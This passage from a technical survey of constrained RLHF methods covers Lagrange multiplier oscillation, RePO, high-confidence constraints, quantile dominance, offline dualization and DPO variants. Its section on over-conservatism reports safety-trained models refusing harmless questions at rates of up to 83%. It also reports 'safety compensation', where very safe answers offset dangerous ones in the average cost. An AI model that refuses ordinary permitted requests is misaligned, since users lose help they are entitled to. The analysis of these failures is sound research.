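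A cap on λ prevents the worst case. With a cap of 5, the largest fall in one update at the same violation is from 5 to 2.7. The cap does not fix the slow restart from a low λ, which is the more practical concern. After a long period of safe responses, λ may be too small to rise quickly if a batch of difficult prompts or a change in the policy brings back harmful responses. A minimum value for λ would limit this delay but add a small permanent penalty.

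### Optimistic primal-dual training

In a February 2026 paper on safe RLHF, Li and colleagues propose a method meant to make the last iterate converge. They motivate it with two examples in which standard updates fail.

The first game is the toy model with β set to zero, so it has no KL term. One player changes x to raise the product xy, while the other changes y to lower it. Each simultaneous update with step size s multiplies the players' distance from the solution by √(1 + s²), so they spiral outward at any step size.

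The second example does have a KL term, with β = 0.05. A policy chooses between two responses and earns a reward of 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The constraint allows it to choose the first at most 30% of the time. The reference model chooses the first exactly 30% of the time, so the best policy is the reference model. Li and colleagues set both step sizes to 0.6. Standard updates oscillated and never settled, while their method converged.

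This failure is consistent with the claim that a KL penalty damps the cycles, because the toy model predicts the same failure. Suppose the policy's parameter is the log odds of the first response and is updated with natural gradient steps, which adjust for how strongly the parameter affects the probabilities. Close to the solution, the updates are then the same as the toy model's with η = 0.6 and β = 0.05.

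The multiplier's effective step is smaller than 0.6 because the multiplier responds to a probability rather than the log odds. A small change in the log odds changes the probability by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 times as much, so α is 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.126. That is more than twice β, so the cycles grow. A full cycle takes about 23 steps, and the swings double in size about every 31 steps. They can't grow forever because a probability stays between 0 and 1 and λ can't go below zero, which fits the persistent oscillation that Li and colleagues report.

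The KL term damps the cycles in this example, but too weakly for such a fast multiplier. A multiplier step below about 0.24 would make the cycles shrink. Updating λ from the new policy's cost would also make them shrink, with the swings near the solution halving about every 46 steps. The failure therefore depends on the step sizes and the order of the updates, and it doesn't mean that every primal-dual run with a KL penalty will oscillate.

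#### The correction

Li and colleagues call their method optimistic because it bases each update on a prediction of the next step. Each round starts with a trial update of the policy and the multipliers. The method then returns to the starting point and makes the real updates, using the trial multipliers to update the policy and the trial policy's cost to update the multipliers.

For their language model experiments, they used a simpler version. If g is the latest gradient for the multiplier, which measures the violation, the update uses

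2g − g_previous

in place of g. This equals g plus its latest change, so it predicts the next violation by assuming that the trend continues. Suppose the violation has fallen from 1 to 0.2. The corrected value is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and λ starts to fall before the cost reaches the threshold. The extra term does much the same job as the derivative term in PID control of β.

In the toy model, this correction cancels one step of delay. With the settings from the table, the swings halve in size about every 140 steps instead of every 277, about the same as if λ used the newest cost. If the cost measurement were ten steps old, the correction would still leave a delay of about nine steps.

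It also makes each update noisier. If the errors in successive cost measurements are independent, the standard deviation of the corrected value is √5 (about 2.2) times that of a single measurement. Much of this extra noise cancels over time, because an error that enters one update with a weight of 2 enters the next with a weight of −1.

#### What the theorem covers

Li and colleagues prove that the last iterate of the full method converges to the solution if the policy can assign any probabilities to responses. They measure error as the KL divergence of the best policy from the current one plus the squared distance of the multipliers from their correct values. A bound on this error shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The proof assumes that some policy strictly satisfies every constraint, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

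The suggested step sizes depend on the largest possible reward and are about one third in the two-response example. In the toy model, plain simultaneous updates would still fail with steps of this size, although the swings would take about 212 steps to double. The optimistic method therefore does more than reduce the step size.

For neural networks, the guarantee is weaker. The policy converges to a region around the best solution, and the size of that region depends on the errors in estimating the updates and on the smallest probability that a policy gives to any response. A response of several hundred tokens can have an extremely small probability, so the bound may be too loose to be useful. The analysis also assumes that the parameters stay within a convex set and that small changes in them cause only limited changes in the log probabilities.

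The experiment is even further from the theorem. The theorem covers predictions for both the policy and the multiplier, but Li and colleagues trained the policy with ordinary PPO and describe the correction only for the multiplier.

#### The experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model

The researchers started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and used the first-round reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Their dataset had about 27,000 training prompts and 3,000 test prompts. They deliberately chose large step sizes to make standard training unstable:

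| Setting | Li and colleagues | Safe RLHF, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, policy | 0.00005 | 0.00000965 |
| Learning rate, critic | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |
| Step size, λ | 0.5 | 0.04 |

At λ = 1 and a violation of 3, a single update multiplies λ by 4.5 with a step size of 0.5 and by 1.13 with a step size of 0.04.

The optimistic version met the safety constraint and kept competitive rewards, while standard training ended with worse safety. When the researchers scored responses to test prompts with the same reward and cost models, the optimistic version also did better on both.

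This is evidence that the correction helps when the steps are too large. It doesn't establish whether the correction is worth having at ordinary step sizes, because the researchers did not report a comparison at the original Safe RLHF settings. Lowering the step size for λ might have fixed standard training just as well. The researchers also plotted the reward and the constraint score but not λ, so it is unclear whether a cycle in λ caused the poor result, because learning rates five to ten times higher can damage a policy in other ways.

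### A bounded multiplier on a small model

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) lets the multiplier move very fast between zero and a fixed maximum. For each batch, the algorithm makes ten multiplier updates with a step size of 0.5 and then one policy update. All ten use the same measured cost, so together they move the multiplier by five times the violation unless it reaches either bound first.

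For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier, so its maximum is at zero if the cost is within the limit and at the upper bound if it isn't. Setting the multiplier to this maximum at every step makes it switch between those two values. In the toy model with β = η = 0.1 and an upper bound of 2, θ rises by about 0.09 per step when it is below the limit and falls by about 0.11 when it is above. It then oscillates within about 0.11 of the limit, a much smaller swing than in the slow cycle.

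The switch works this well only if the cost measurement is current and accurate. If the measurement lagged, the policy would keep moving in the wrong direction for several steps before the switch changed.

The researchers tested the algorithm by fine-tuning Pythia-70m on 10,000 examples from the Safe RLHF data, with 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models, eight responses per prompt and a cost threshold of zero. They also turned on the adaptive KL controller. Averaged over five random seeds, the Lagrangian fell steadily and then leveled off. (The paper minimizes the Lagrangian, so lower is better.)

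The Lagrangian's curve can be flat either because training has converged or because the multiplier and the violation are cycling. The constraint term is the multiplier times the violation, so a multiplier of 2 with a violation of 0.5 contributes the same amount as a multiplier of 0.5 with a violation of 2. Averaging over seeds can also hide a cycle, because the runs may peak at different times.

The theorem behind the algorithm requires the objective to be strongly concave in the multiplier, meaning curved enough to have a single peak that moves smoothly as the policy changes. The safety objective is linear in the multiplier, so the theorem does not apply to it, and its peak can jump from one end of the multiplier's range to the other.

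### How much oscillation has anyone measured?

Few papers plot a multiplier from a language model run. The All-PPO and ξ-PPO runs on GPT-2 provide the clearest evidence of oscillation. The multiplier in the image version of Safe RLHF also fluctuated for part of the run.

Dai and colleagues plot λ and the average cost for the first round of the original Safe RLHF to show that λ falls once the model meets the constraint. The method should behave this way, and the fall is not evidence of repeated cycles. The plot covers only one of the three rounds, and its cost is a moving average, which would hide any fast oscillation.

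None of these papers reports how long a cycle lasts, how large the swings in harm are or how quickly they die out. Researchers have observed unstable multipliers in language model training, but the explanation in terms of delay and damping comes from theory and small examples. Noise in the cost estimates, changes in the prompts or an unstable policy could also make λ fluctuate without a true cycle.

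Researchers could distinguish these explanations with better logs. In a true cycle, λ peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, as in the table, while random fluctuations have no regular period. Another check is to make the step size α four times larger, which should halve the period, since the toy model's period is close to 2π/√(ηα). This check would take only a few extra runs, as long as the researchers published λ and the unsmoothed cost separately for each seed.

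## When the constraint makes a model too cautious, or not cautious enough

Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program). The model can also still give dangerous answers to some prompts while its average cost stays within the limit.

### Three causes of over-conservatism

A model is too cautious when it gives up more helpfulness than the intended constraint requires. This can happen because the multiplier stays high after the policy has met the constraint, because the threshold is stricter than the developer intended, or because the cost model scores harmless answers on sensitive subjects as harmful. In the last two cases, the multiplier works correctly but enforces a bad constraint.

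| Cause | Average cost | λ | What people find when they read the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier stays high | Well below the threshold | Still high, or stuck at a minimum | Answers are safer than the threshold requires |
| Threshold too strict | At the threshold | Steady and above zero | Cost scores look right, but the threshold rules out acceptable answers |
| Cost model overstates harm | At the threshold | Steady and above zero | Many answers with positive costs are harmless |

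The training log alone isn't enough to distinguish the last two causes. A developer has to sample answers with positive costs and ask people whether those answers are really harmful.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* contains a likely example of the first cause. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B with Safe RLHF at a cost threshold of 0 and kept λ at or above 1. On test prompts, the average cost ended at −6.92, far below the limit, while average helpfulness fell 1.20 points below the starting model's. At λ = 1, cost still has half the combined weight, so training kept penalizing it after the constraint was met. Some of the drop in helpfulness may be appropriate, because a reward model for helpfulness also rewards following harmful instructions.

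A threshold can become stricter without anyone changing it. This may have happened in Safe RLHF's later rounds, when the scale of the costs shrank. If a new cost model halves every response's score, a threshold of −3 is as strict as −6 was before.

For the third cause, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of Safe RLHF's cost model scoring safe answers as harmful, meaning above zero. In one, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response advises calling a locksmith. The cost model gives this response a score of 0.80. In another, a user wants to get sensitive information from government databases. The response refuses and calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical", and the cost model gives it 0.70. A policy trained on such scores would learn to avoid alarming words as well as harmful advice.

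Pandit and colleagues blame this partly on sensitivity to keywords and partly on the comparisons in the training data. When annotators compare two safe responses, they still have to mark one as more harmful, which raises its cost. Five responses produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the researchers argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels.

The counting argument doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published for Safe RLHF, which includes both responses' labels in every comparison. Suppose all five responses are safe and all costs start at zero. Four comparisons push up the cost of the most harmful response, and four label terms push it down equally hard. As the other responses' costs fall, the upward push weakens, so this cost falls too. Keyword sensitivity is therefore the more convincing explanation. The examples show that such errors happen, but not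 how often.

### The same failure with a KL penalty

A KL limit can be too tight for three reasons. β can stay high after the divergence has fallen, because the adaptive controller needs about 34 updates to halve β. The measured KL can be too high, for example when code replaces negative token differences with zero. The target can also be too low.

If a developer copies a KL target of 0.25 nats per token into code that measures KL over whole responses, a 24-token response gets a target of 0.25 nats instead of the intended 6. Under the Gaussian approximation from the controller section, the policy can raise its reward by only 0.71 standard deviations, compared with 3.46 at the intended target. In the log, the divergence stays on target and β holds steady at a high value, while the reward barely rises.

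A fixed β that is too high keeps the KL divergence near zero, which also prevents the policy from becoming safer. If the reference model is harmful, the Lagrange multiplier λ has to rise much higher to have the same effect on cost.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Ouyang and colleagues got poor human ratings at β = 2. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) cites earlier work in which direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, did best at a β of about 0.1 and worse at 1 or more. But in the paper's own experiments, changing β in DPO did not predictably limit drift, so the DPO result is weak evidence about KL penalties in PPO.

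### How safe answers pay for dangerous ones

Suppose 90% of a model's responses have a cost of −3 and 10% have a cost of +20. The average cost is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 20 = −0.7, which satisfies a constraint that the average be at most 0. λ therefore falls and training puts more weight on helpfulness, even though one response in ten is severely harmful.

The paper on rectified policy optimization calls this "safety compensation" and gives evidence that it occurs in practice. Beaver-v1, the model from Safe RLHF's first round, had an average cost of −12.50 on the test prompts, but 9.4% of its responses were unsafe according to the cost model. In training runs with five random seeds, about a third of the responses in each Safe RLHF batch were still unsafe near the end. In one set of runs, the starting model's average cost on the training prompts was already below the threshold, although nearly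 half its responses were unsafe, and Safe RLHF did not make the model any safer on those prompts.

A developer who notices the problem might tighten the threshold to −2. The policy could meet it by cutting the share of dangerous responses from 10% to 4.3%. It could also keep that share at 10% and lower the cost of the other responses from −3 to −4.4, for example by adding warnings or refusing more often.

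Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive how fast the best policy's average cost falls as λ rises. Their result shows which prompts change first. For a slight rise in λ, the average cost on a prompt falls at a rate of

(variance of the cost among the policy's responses to that prompt) / β.

A higher λ has the most effect on prompts where the policy already gives a mixture of safer and riskier responses. If the policy answers a dangerous prompt harmfully almost every time, the variance in harmfulness across its responses is close to zero, and λ has almost no effect at first.

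In the example, suppose the policy answers the easy prompts frankly two thirds of the time, with a cost of −2, and guardedly the rest of the time, with a cost of −5, for an average of −3. On the dangerous prompts, it refuses one time in a million, with a cost of −5, and otherwise gives the harmful answer. The table shows how the best policy changes as λ rises.

| Rise in λ, divided by β | Guarded answers, easy prompts | Refusals, dangerous prompts | Average cost |
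|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.0001% | −0.7 |
| 0.2 | 48% | 0.015% | −1.1 |
| 0.4 | 62% | 2% | −1.5 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 77% | −3.7 |

With a threshold of −1, λ would stop rising before the second row. Answers to easy prompts would become more guarded, while answers to dangerous ones would barely change. In theory, a large enough λ fixes the dangerous prompts, because their costs differ so much. But PPO learns only from responses the policy generates, and a run may never produce the one refusal in a million. λ could then keep rising and make the easy answers more guarded, with no effect on the dangerous ones.

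The same model can be too cautious in some responses and not cautious enough in others. The Safe RLHF version of Llama-3.2-3B had an average cost of −6.92 and reduced helpfulness, but it still gave unsafe responses 23% of the time.

### Penalizing only the violations

Rectified policy optimization (RePO) replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). A very safe response then counts as zero and can't offset a dangerous one. The objective is

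maximize E[ R − λ · max(C, 0) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The algorithm trains the policy only on helpfulness for the safe responses in each batch, and on Safe RLHF's weighted combination of reward and cost for the unsafe ones. In the table's example, λ would no longer affect training on the easy prompts, because both the frank and the guarded answers have negative costs.

The weight follows the rule

λ ← min( λ + α · average of max(C, 0), λ_max ).

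The average can't be negative, so λ never falls. In the 90/10 example, this average is 2, which raises λ, whereas the ordinary average of −0.7 would lower it. With the published settings for Alpaca-7B (α = 0.1, λ starting at 1 and capped at 15), λ would rise by 0.2 per update and reach its cap after 70 updates if the costs did not change.

The researchers describe λ as a penalty rather than a Lagrange multiplier. The usual theory of multipliers requires some policy to satisfy the constraint with some margin, which may be impossible when every response has to be safe. A language model also gives some probability to almost any text, so the average violation never reaches zero. In a long enough run, λ would therefore rise to its cap, and the developer's chosen cap would be the final penalty.

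The researchers compared RePO with Safe RLHF, using the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models to score the responses. They also used GPT-4o to judge the safety of responses to separate prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
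| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

On Alpaca-7B, the two methods have fairly close average costs, but the cost model classifies less than half as many of RePO's responses as unsafe. This would be expected if RePO reduces compensation. The paper treats the comparison as a test of the max(C, 0) operator alone, but the setups also differed in other ways. For Alpaca-7B, the baseline was the released Beaver-v1. For Llama, the two methods used different learning rates, and RePO also multiplied the helpfulness term by 0.05.

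RePO does not correct for a cost model that overstates harm. If the cost model gives a harmless answer a cost of 0.8, that answer counts as a violation, and at λ = 15 cost has 94% of the weight. The GPT-4o safety test would not reveal this excess caution, because a model that refused everything could do well on a test made up mostly of unsafe instructions, requests for hateful content and other malicious requests.

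### A safety margin on the average

High-confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF) addresses a different weakness of Safe RLHF. A training run only estimates the average cost from samples, so a model that seems to meet the threshold may not really do so. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore add a margin during training:

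average cost + K · (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ threshold.

K depends on the batch size, the number of prompts held back for a final test and the accepted risk of error, δ. It combines two statistical margins, one multiplied by 4 and the other by 2. Training compares many models on the same data, which would make the estimate too optimistic without these factors.

After training, the algorithm runs the model on the held-out prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the threshold, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. If the test's assumptions hold, the probability that the algorithm returns a model whose true average cost exceeds the threshold is at most δ.

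This design is deliberately somewhat cautious. With a batch size of 128, δ = 0.1 and 4,000 held-out prompts, K is about 0.5. The costs in the 90/10 example have a standard deviation of 6.9, so the training constraint requires an average cost of about −3.4 instead of 0.

The margin makes it harder for easy answers to compensate for dangerous ones, but doesn't prevent it. Lowering the cost of the easy answers reduces the average and slightly increases the spread, so each step is still about 83% as effective as under the ordinary constraint. Easy answers with a cost of −6.6 would satisfy the training constraint even if no dangerous response changed. The final test is easier to pass. It would accept the original 90/10 model, whose upper bound on 4,000 responses is about −0.56. The guarantee covers only the average cost, not the share of dangerous responses.

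The researchers trained the cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, so a threshold of 0 could be stricter or looser than the developer intended.

In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B at δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model above the threshold. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would be only a 4% chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials. In single trials with Llama-3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five thresholds from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF missed those at −9 and −12.

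GPT-4 also compared the two methods' Llama models on 100 test prompts. HC-RLHF won 55% of the comparisons and lost 30% on helpfulness, and won 46% and lost 29% on harmlessness. The gain in helpfulness probably comes from differences in how well each run trained, or in how GPT-4 and the reward model judge helpfulness. The stricter constraint itself can't explain the gain, because every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the ordinary one, so the best reward under it is never higher.

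### A constraint on the whole cost distribution

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD) compares the policy's costs with the reference model's at every quantile. The 0.9 quantile, for instance, is the cost that 90% of responses do not exceed. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, require

∫ w(q) · max( Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0 ) dq ≥ κ,

where Q_ref and Q_π are the two models' costs at quantile q, w sets how much each quantile matters, and κ is the required improvement. An ordinary multiplier λ enforces the constraint.

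The weights determine whether low costs on easy answers can offset high costs on dangerous ones. With equal weights, the constraint limits the average cost if the policy is no worse than the reference model at any quantile. If the policy is worse at some quantiles, the constraint is weaker than a limit on average cost, because max(…, 0) counts those quantiles as zero. Suppose the reference model's costs are 0 for 90% of responses and 20 for the rest, and the policy's are −12 and 25. The measured improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies the κ of 10 used in the experiments, even though the cost of the worst 10% of responses rose from 20 to 25.

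Giving more weight to the worst responses avoids this. One option is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the cost of only the worst responses. With all the weight on the worst tenth, the example scores zero and fails.

Similarly, the training signal gives a response credit for each quantile that its cost doesn't exceed, in proportion to that quantile's weight. Under CVaR, an easy answer with a cost of −3 is already below every quantile that has any weight, so making it more guarded earns no extra credit.

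The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with each weighting and three random seeds. The cost model measured safety on test prompts from the training dataset, where Safe RLHF scored 93%. GPT-4o-mini compared each version with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts outside the training data.

| Weighting | Safe responses | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38% | 40% |
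| Linear | 94% | 34% | 29% |
| Power | 96% | 30% | 21% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28% | 20% |
| CVaR | 97% | 29% | 25% |

Weightings that emphasize high costs did better than Safe RLHF, but equal weights did not. The CVaR models had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, which is the intended tradeoff. However, their lead on HarmBench is smaller than the variation between seeds. As in HC-RLHF, the cost model learned only from comparisons, so the percentages of responses counted as safe depend on a zero point that the labels don't determine.

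The CVaR and linear versions scored lower on helpfulness than Safe RLHF, even though CVaR should in theory leave the easy answers unaffected. The power, exponential and equal-weight versions scored about the same as Safe RLHF.

### How often do these models refuse harmless requests?

The main results for RePO, HC-RLHF and RAD measure caution only through helpfulness scores, which are a poor substitute for counting wrongful refusals. On a harmful prompt, a lower score may reflect a correct refusal. On harmless prompts, longer, more detailed answers can offset refusals in the average score, much as very safe answers offset dangerous ones in the average cost.

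Liang and colleagues measured refusals directly by giving models harmless factual questions from TruthfulQA and using GPT-4o to identify the refusals. The Safe RLHF model refused 21% of the questions and the Reward Soup model 19%, compared with 6.5% and 6.7% for models trained with two methods based on DPO.

Reward Soup has a high refusal rate but no multiplier, so an adaptive λ isn't necessary for frequent refusals. Liang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning overoptimizes the harmlessness score. They also tested their own Preference Vector method using models trained with PPO instead of DPO, again without a multiplier. Refusals rose from 10% to 70% on LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 26% to 83% on Mistral-7B. These rates may overstate the effect of PPO alone, because the method adds the difference between two oppositely trained models, which can exaggerate what each has learned.

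TruthfulQA is also a limited test of over-conservatism, since it wasn't designed around harmless questions that sound dangerous. XSTest and OR-Bench were designed to include such questions, like the one about the Python process. Cherednichenko and Klypa used both benchmarks to test models from eight families after training them on Safe RLHF's preference data. DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that uses the safety labels, made the models much safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. IPO largely avoided the extra refusals but improved safety only slightly.

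DPO therefore looks restrained on TruthfulQA and over-cautious on prompts with alarming words. Neither DPO nor SafeDPO has a multiplier that could stay too high or a separate cost model that could score an answer wrongly, so their extra refusals must come from the preference data or from how the methods learn from it. Better control of λ would not remove any problem that Safe RLHF inherits from the same data.

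## Setting the multiplier before training, or doing without it

Online methods search for the right λ while the policy is still changing. A developer can instead search before training. The tilted-reference formula from the background section gives the best policy for any λ, so a developer can calculate how that policy would score without training it, and can try many values of λ with little compute.

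### The dual function

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, work this out for a fixed dataset of human comparisons. Let r be the score to maximize and s a second score whose average must be at least b. For a given λ, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp((r + λs)/β) and rescales. The Lagrangian's value at this policy is the dual function:

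g(λ) = β · E[ log Σ π₀(y|x) · exp( (r(x, y) + λ · s(x, y)) / β ) ] − λb,

where the sum runs over responses and the expectation over prompts.

For any policy that meets the floor b, the Lagrangian is at least as high as the ordinary objective, because the extra term λ(E[s] − b) is zero or positive. So g(λ) is never lower than the best result possible within the constraint. The right λ minimizes g, and this minimum equals that best result, provided some policy can exceed the floor.

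The first two derivatives are

g′(λ) = (average of s under the best policy for λ) − b

g″(λ) = (average over prompts of the variance of s under that policy) / β.

The gradient is the constraint gap. When it is negative, the policy misses the floor and λ should rise; when it is positive, λ should fall, or stay at zero if it is already there. The second derivative can't be negative because a variance can't, so g is convex and the search can't get stuck at a false minimum. The variance is also at most a quarter of the squared range of s, which limits how fast the gradient can change, so g is smooth.

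Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B equal probability. A scores 1 on r and 0 on s, B scores 0 on r and 1 on s, β is 0.5, and the average of s must be at least 0.6. The best policy then chooses B with probability σ((λ − 1)/0.5). A developer who knows that λ is between 0 and 4 can halve the interval repeatedly:

| λ tried | Probability of B | Constraint gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | +0.281 |
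| 1 | 0.500 | −0.100 |
| 1.5 | 0.731 | +0.131 |
| 1.25 | 0.622 | +0.022 |
| 1.125 | 0.562 | −0.038 |

The search closes in on 1.203. Every row takes only arithmetic on stored scores.

Gradient steps also work, and they use the same update as an online multiplier. The calculation uses the best policy for the current λ at every step, so it does not have the lag between policy and λ that caused the cycles described earlier. If the step size is at most one divided by the largest possible g″, λ rises from zero toward the solution without overshooting it. Latham and Moharrami can therefore guarantee that, after T steps, the last iterate's remaining violation is at most the error in the estimated score s plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/(T + 1). A more conservative version raises the floor by the possible error in s before searching.

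### A test on stored responses

Latham and Moharrami tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from the Safe RLHF project with about 74,000 training comparisons and 7,000 test comparisons. They reversed the usual roles, maximizing safety subject to a floor on helpfulness. They set this floor 70% of the way from the reference policy's average helpfulness to the highest average possible with the stored responses.

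| | Reference, training data | New policy, training data | New policy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | −1.8997 | −1.6034 | −1.6044 |
| Helpfulness score (floor −0.6473) | −0.8867 | −0.6479 | −0.6287 |
| Estimated violation | 0.2394 | 0.0006 | 0.0000 |

The search for λ worked, and safety improved. However, the researchers calculated the policy's probabilities directly from the formula instead of training a language model, and the policy only chose between the two responses already stored for each prompt. The scores came from simple linear models of the text, and nobody checked whether people would find the chosen responses safer or more helpful.

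In the experiment, the researchers also departed from the theory by changing the step size with a rule of thumb and by using the average of all 1,000 values of λ instead of the last one. Averaging is harmless here because an average λ is still a single number that defines a policy, unlike the average of a neural network's parameters over a run.

### One-shot dualization

A language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so the dual function has to be estimated from samples. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a reproduction of Alpaca-7B to generate 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They scored the responses with Safe RLHF's first-round reward and cost models, found λ by gradient descent, and then trained the policy once with that λ.

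Huang and colleagues trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO treats β times the log ratio of a response's probabilities under the policy and the reference model as the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. It adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict which response people preferred. Nobody had labelled pairs by the combined score r + λs, so Huang and colleagues generated the labels by drawing each winner at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from that score.

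A second version trains two models with DPO, one on helpfulness comparisons and one on safety comparisons, and uses their log ratios to the reference model in place of scores from reward and cost models.

Both versions constrain how much safety improves over the reference model, not the absolute level of safety. This suits scores learned from comparisons, which have no fixed zero.

The researchers tested eight values of the required improvement, from −1.4 to 5.4. The calculation predicted the safety of the trained models well, and the models nearly met their constraints. This is good evidence that one DPO run can come close to the ideal policy for a given λ. It is weaker evidence about actual safety, because the researchers used the same cost model to choose λ and to measure the result.

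The number of samples also limits the estimate. Reweighting 128 equally weighted samples can't produce a distribution more than log 128, or 4.85 nats, from the original. If a constraint requires a policy 10 nats away, the calculation underestimates how much a given λ would improve safety and tends to set λ too high.

Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in the score models cause only small losses in the objective and the constraint. The proof measures those errors on the reference model's responses. It also assumes that the true best policy meets the constraint according to the estimated safety scores as well. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* objects that this assumption is hard to check.

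### Training for one goal, then the other

Stepwise alignment leaves the choice of λ to the developer. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, start from the fact that

exp((r + λs)/β) = exp(r/β) · exp(λs/β).

Tilting the reference model by both scores at once is therefore the same as tilting it by the reward and then tilting the result by the safety score. In practice, a developer trains for helpfulness with KL coefficient β, uses the resulting model as the new reference, and trains for safety with coefficient β/λ. With β = 0.1 and λ = 2, the second coefficient is 0.05.

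The two steps can use different prompts and algorithms. For example, the safety step can use a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad. In theory, the steps can be done in either order, but the proof works only for the KL divergence with the policy as its first argument.

The theory assumes that some policy satisfies the safety constraint by some margin. It also relies on the best λ but doesn't give a way to find it, so a developer has to try several values of β/λ. Wachi and colleagues also offer a variant that merges model parameters to adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. They report that stepwise alignment improved both qualities in Alpaca-7B more than Safe RLHF did.

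Primal-dual DPO also begins by training a model π_r on helpfulness comparisons. It then trains the policy π on harmfulness comparisons, using π_r in place of a reward model. For a pair in which y₁ is more harmful than y₂, the loss is

−log σ( (β/λ) · [ log π_r(y₁|x)/π(y₁|x) − log π_r(y₂|x)/π(y₂|x) ] ).

The published formula also contains the original reference model, but that model cancels out, leaving the ordinary DPO loss with π_r as the reference model, β/λ as the coefficient and the safer response as the winner. With a fixed λ, this is exactly the second step of stepwise alignment with DPO.

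The researchers nevertheless found that their method did better than plain stepwise alignment and about as well as the merged variant. Because the losses are identical, the difference must come from something else, such as the choice of λ, the starting weights or the training data.

Primal-dual DPO can also adapt λ. After each round of training, the algorithm estimates the new policy's average cost and adjusts λ accordingly. In the theoretical version, people label each sampled response several times as safe or unsafe, and the share of unsafe labels determines its cost (a 73% share corresponds to a cost of 1). The experiments instead used a cost model from the Safe RLHF project. The adaptive version did significantly better than the merged variant of stepwise alignment, though it needed four GPUs rather than one.

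The theory assumes a known upper bound on λ, which the researchers tuned by experiment. As with other primal-dual methods, the guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all the rounds, not to the last iterate.

### Repeating DPO for each λ

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, find λ by training repeatedly. For each λ, they relabel the comparisons according to r − λc, using a reward model and a cost model, then run DPO and measure the resulting policy's cost. They use this cost to compute the gradient for updating λ. Each update requires a training run, but it uses the actual policy's cost. The theory assumes that there are enough relabelled pairs and that the new labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

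They tested models based on Llama-2-7B on 2,000 prompts, with five responses each and a limit of 0 on the average cost.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Liu and colleagues consider λ = 0.4 the best choice because that model has the highest reward among those that meet the limit. Beaver-v1 is far below the limit and has a much lower reward, although it also started from a different fine-tuned model.

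The costs at λ = 0.4 vary widely, with a reported spread of 16.70. If that is a standard deviation and the costs are roughly normal, about 49% of the responses have a cost above zero, even though the average meets the limit. The same estimate for λ = 1 is 22%.

### SafeDPO: no multiplier at all

SafeDPO (Kim et al., 2025) builds safety into the preference comparisons. Each response is labeled safe or unsafe. If the preferred response in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, the method makes the safe one preferred. It then trains the policy with DPO. It needs no reward model, cost model or λ, but it depends on accurate labels.

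On these mixed pairs, a safe response always beats an unsafe one, however much more helpful the unsafe one is. The method also adds a margin to the loss for mixed pairs, which *BSO* (2026) describes as a heuristic that does not follow from the original objective. A developer can change the margin, but can't set an average cost for the method to meet.

SafeDPO trains only one model, but it performed significantly worse than primal-dual DPO in the latter's experiments.

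### A fixed penalty that switches off

Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF) keeps PPO but replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty. Pandit and colleagues object that the guarantees for multipliers hold only on average over training, and that nobody can usefully average the parameters of a large model. Their objective is

maximize J_R − λ · max(J_C, 0),

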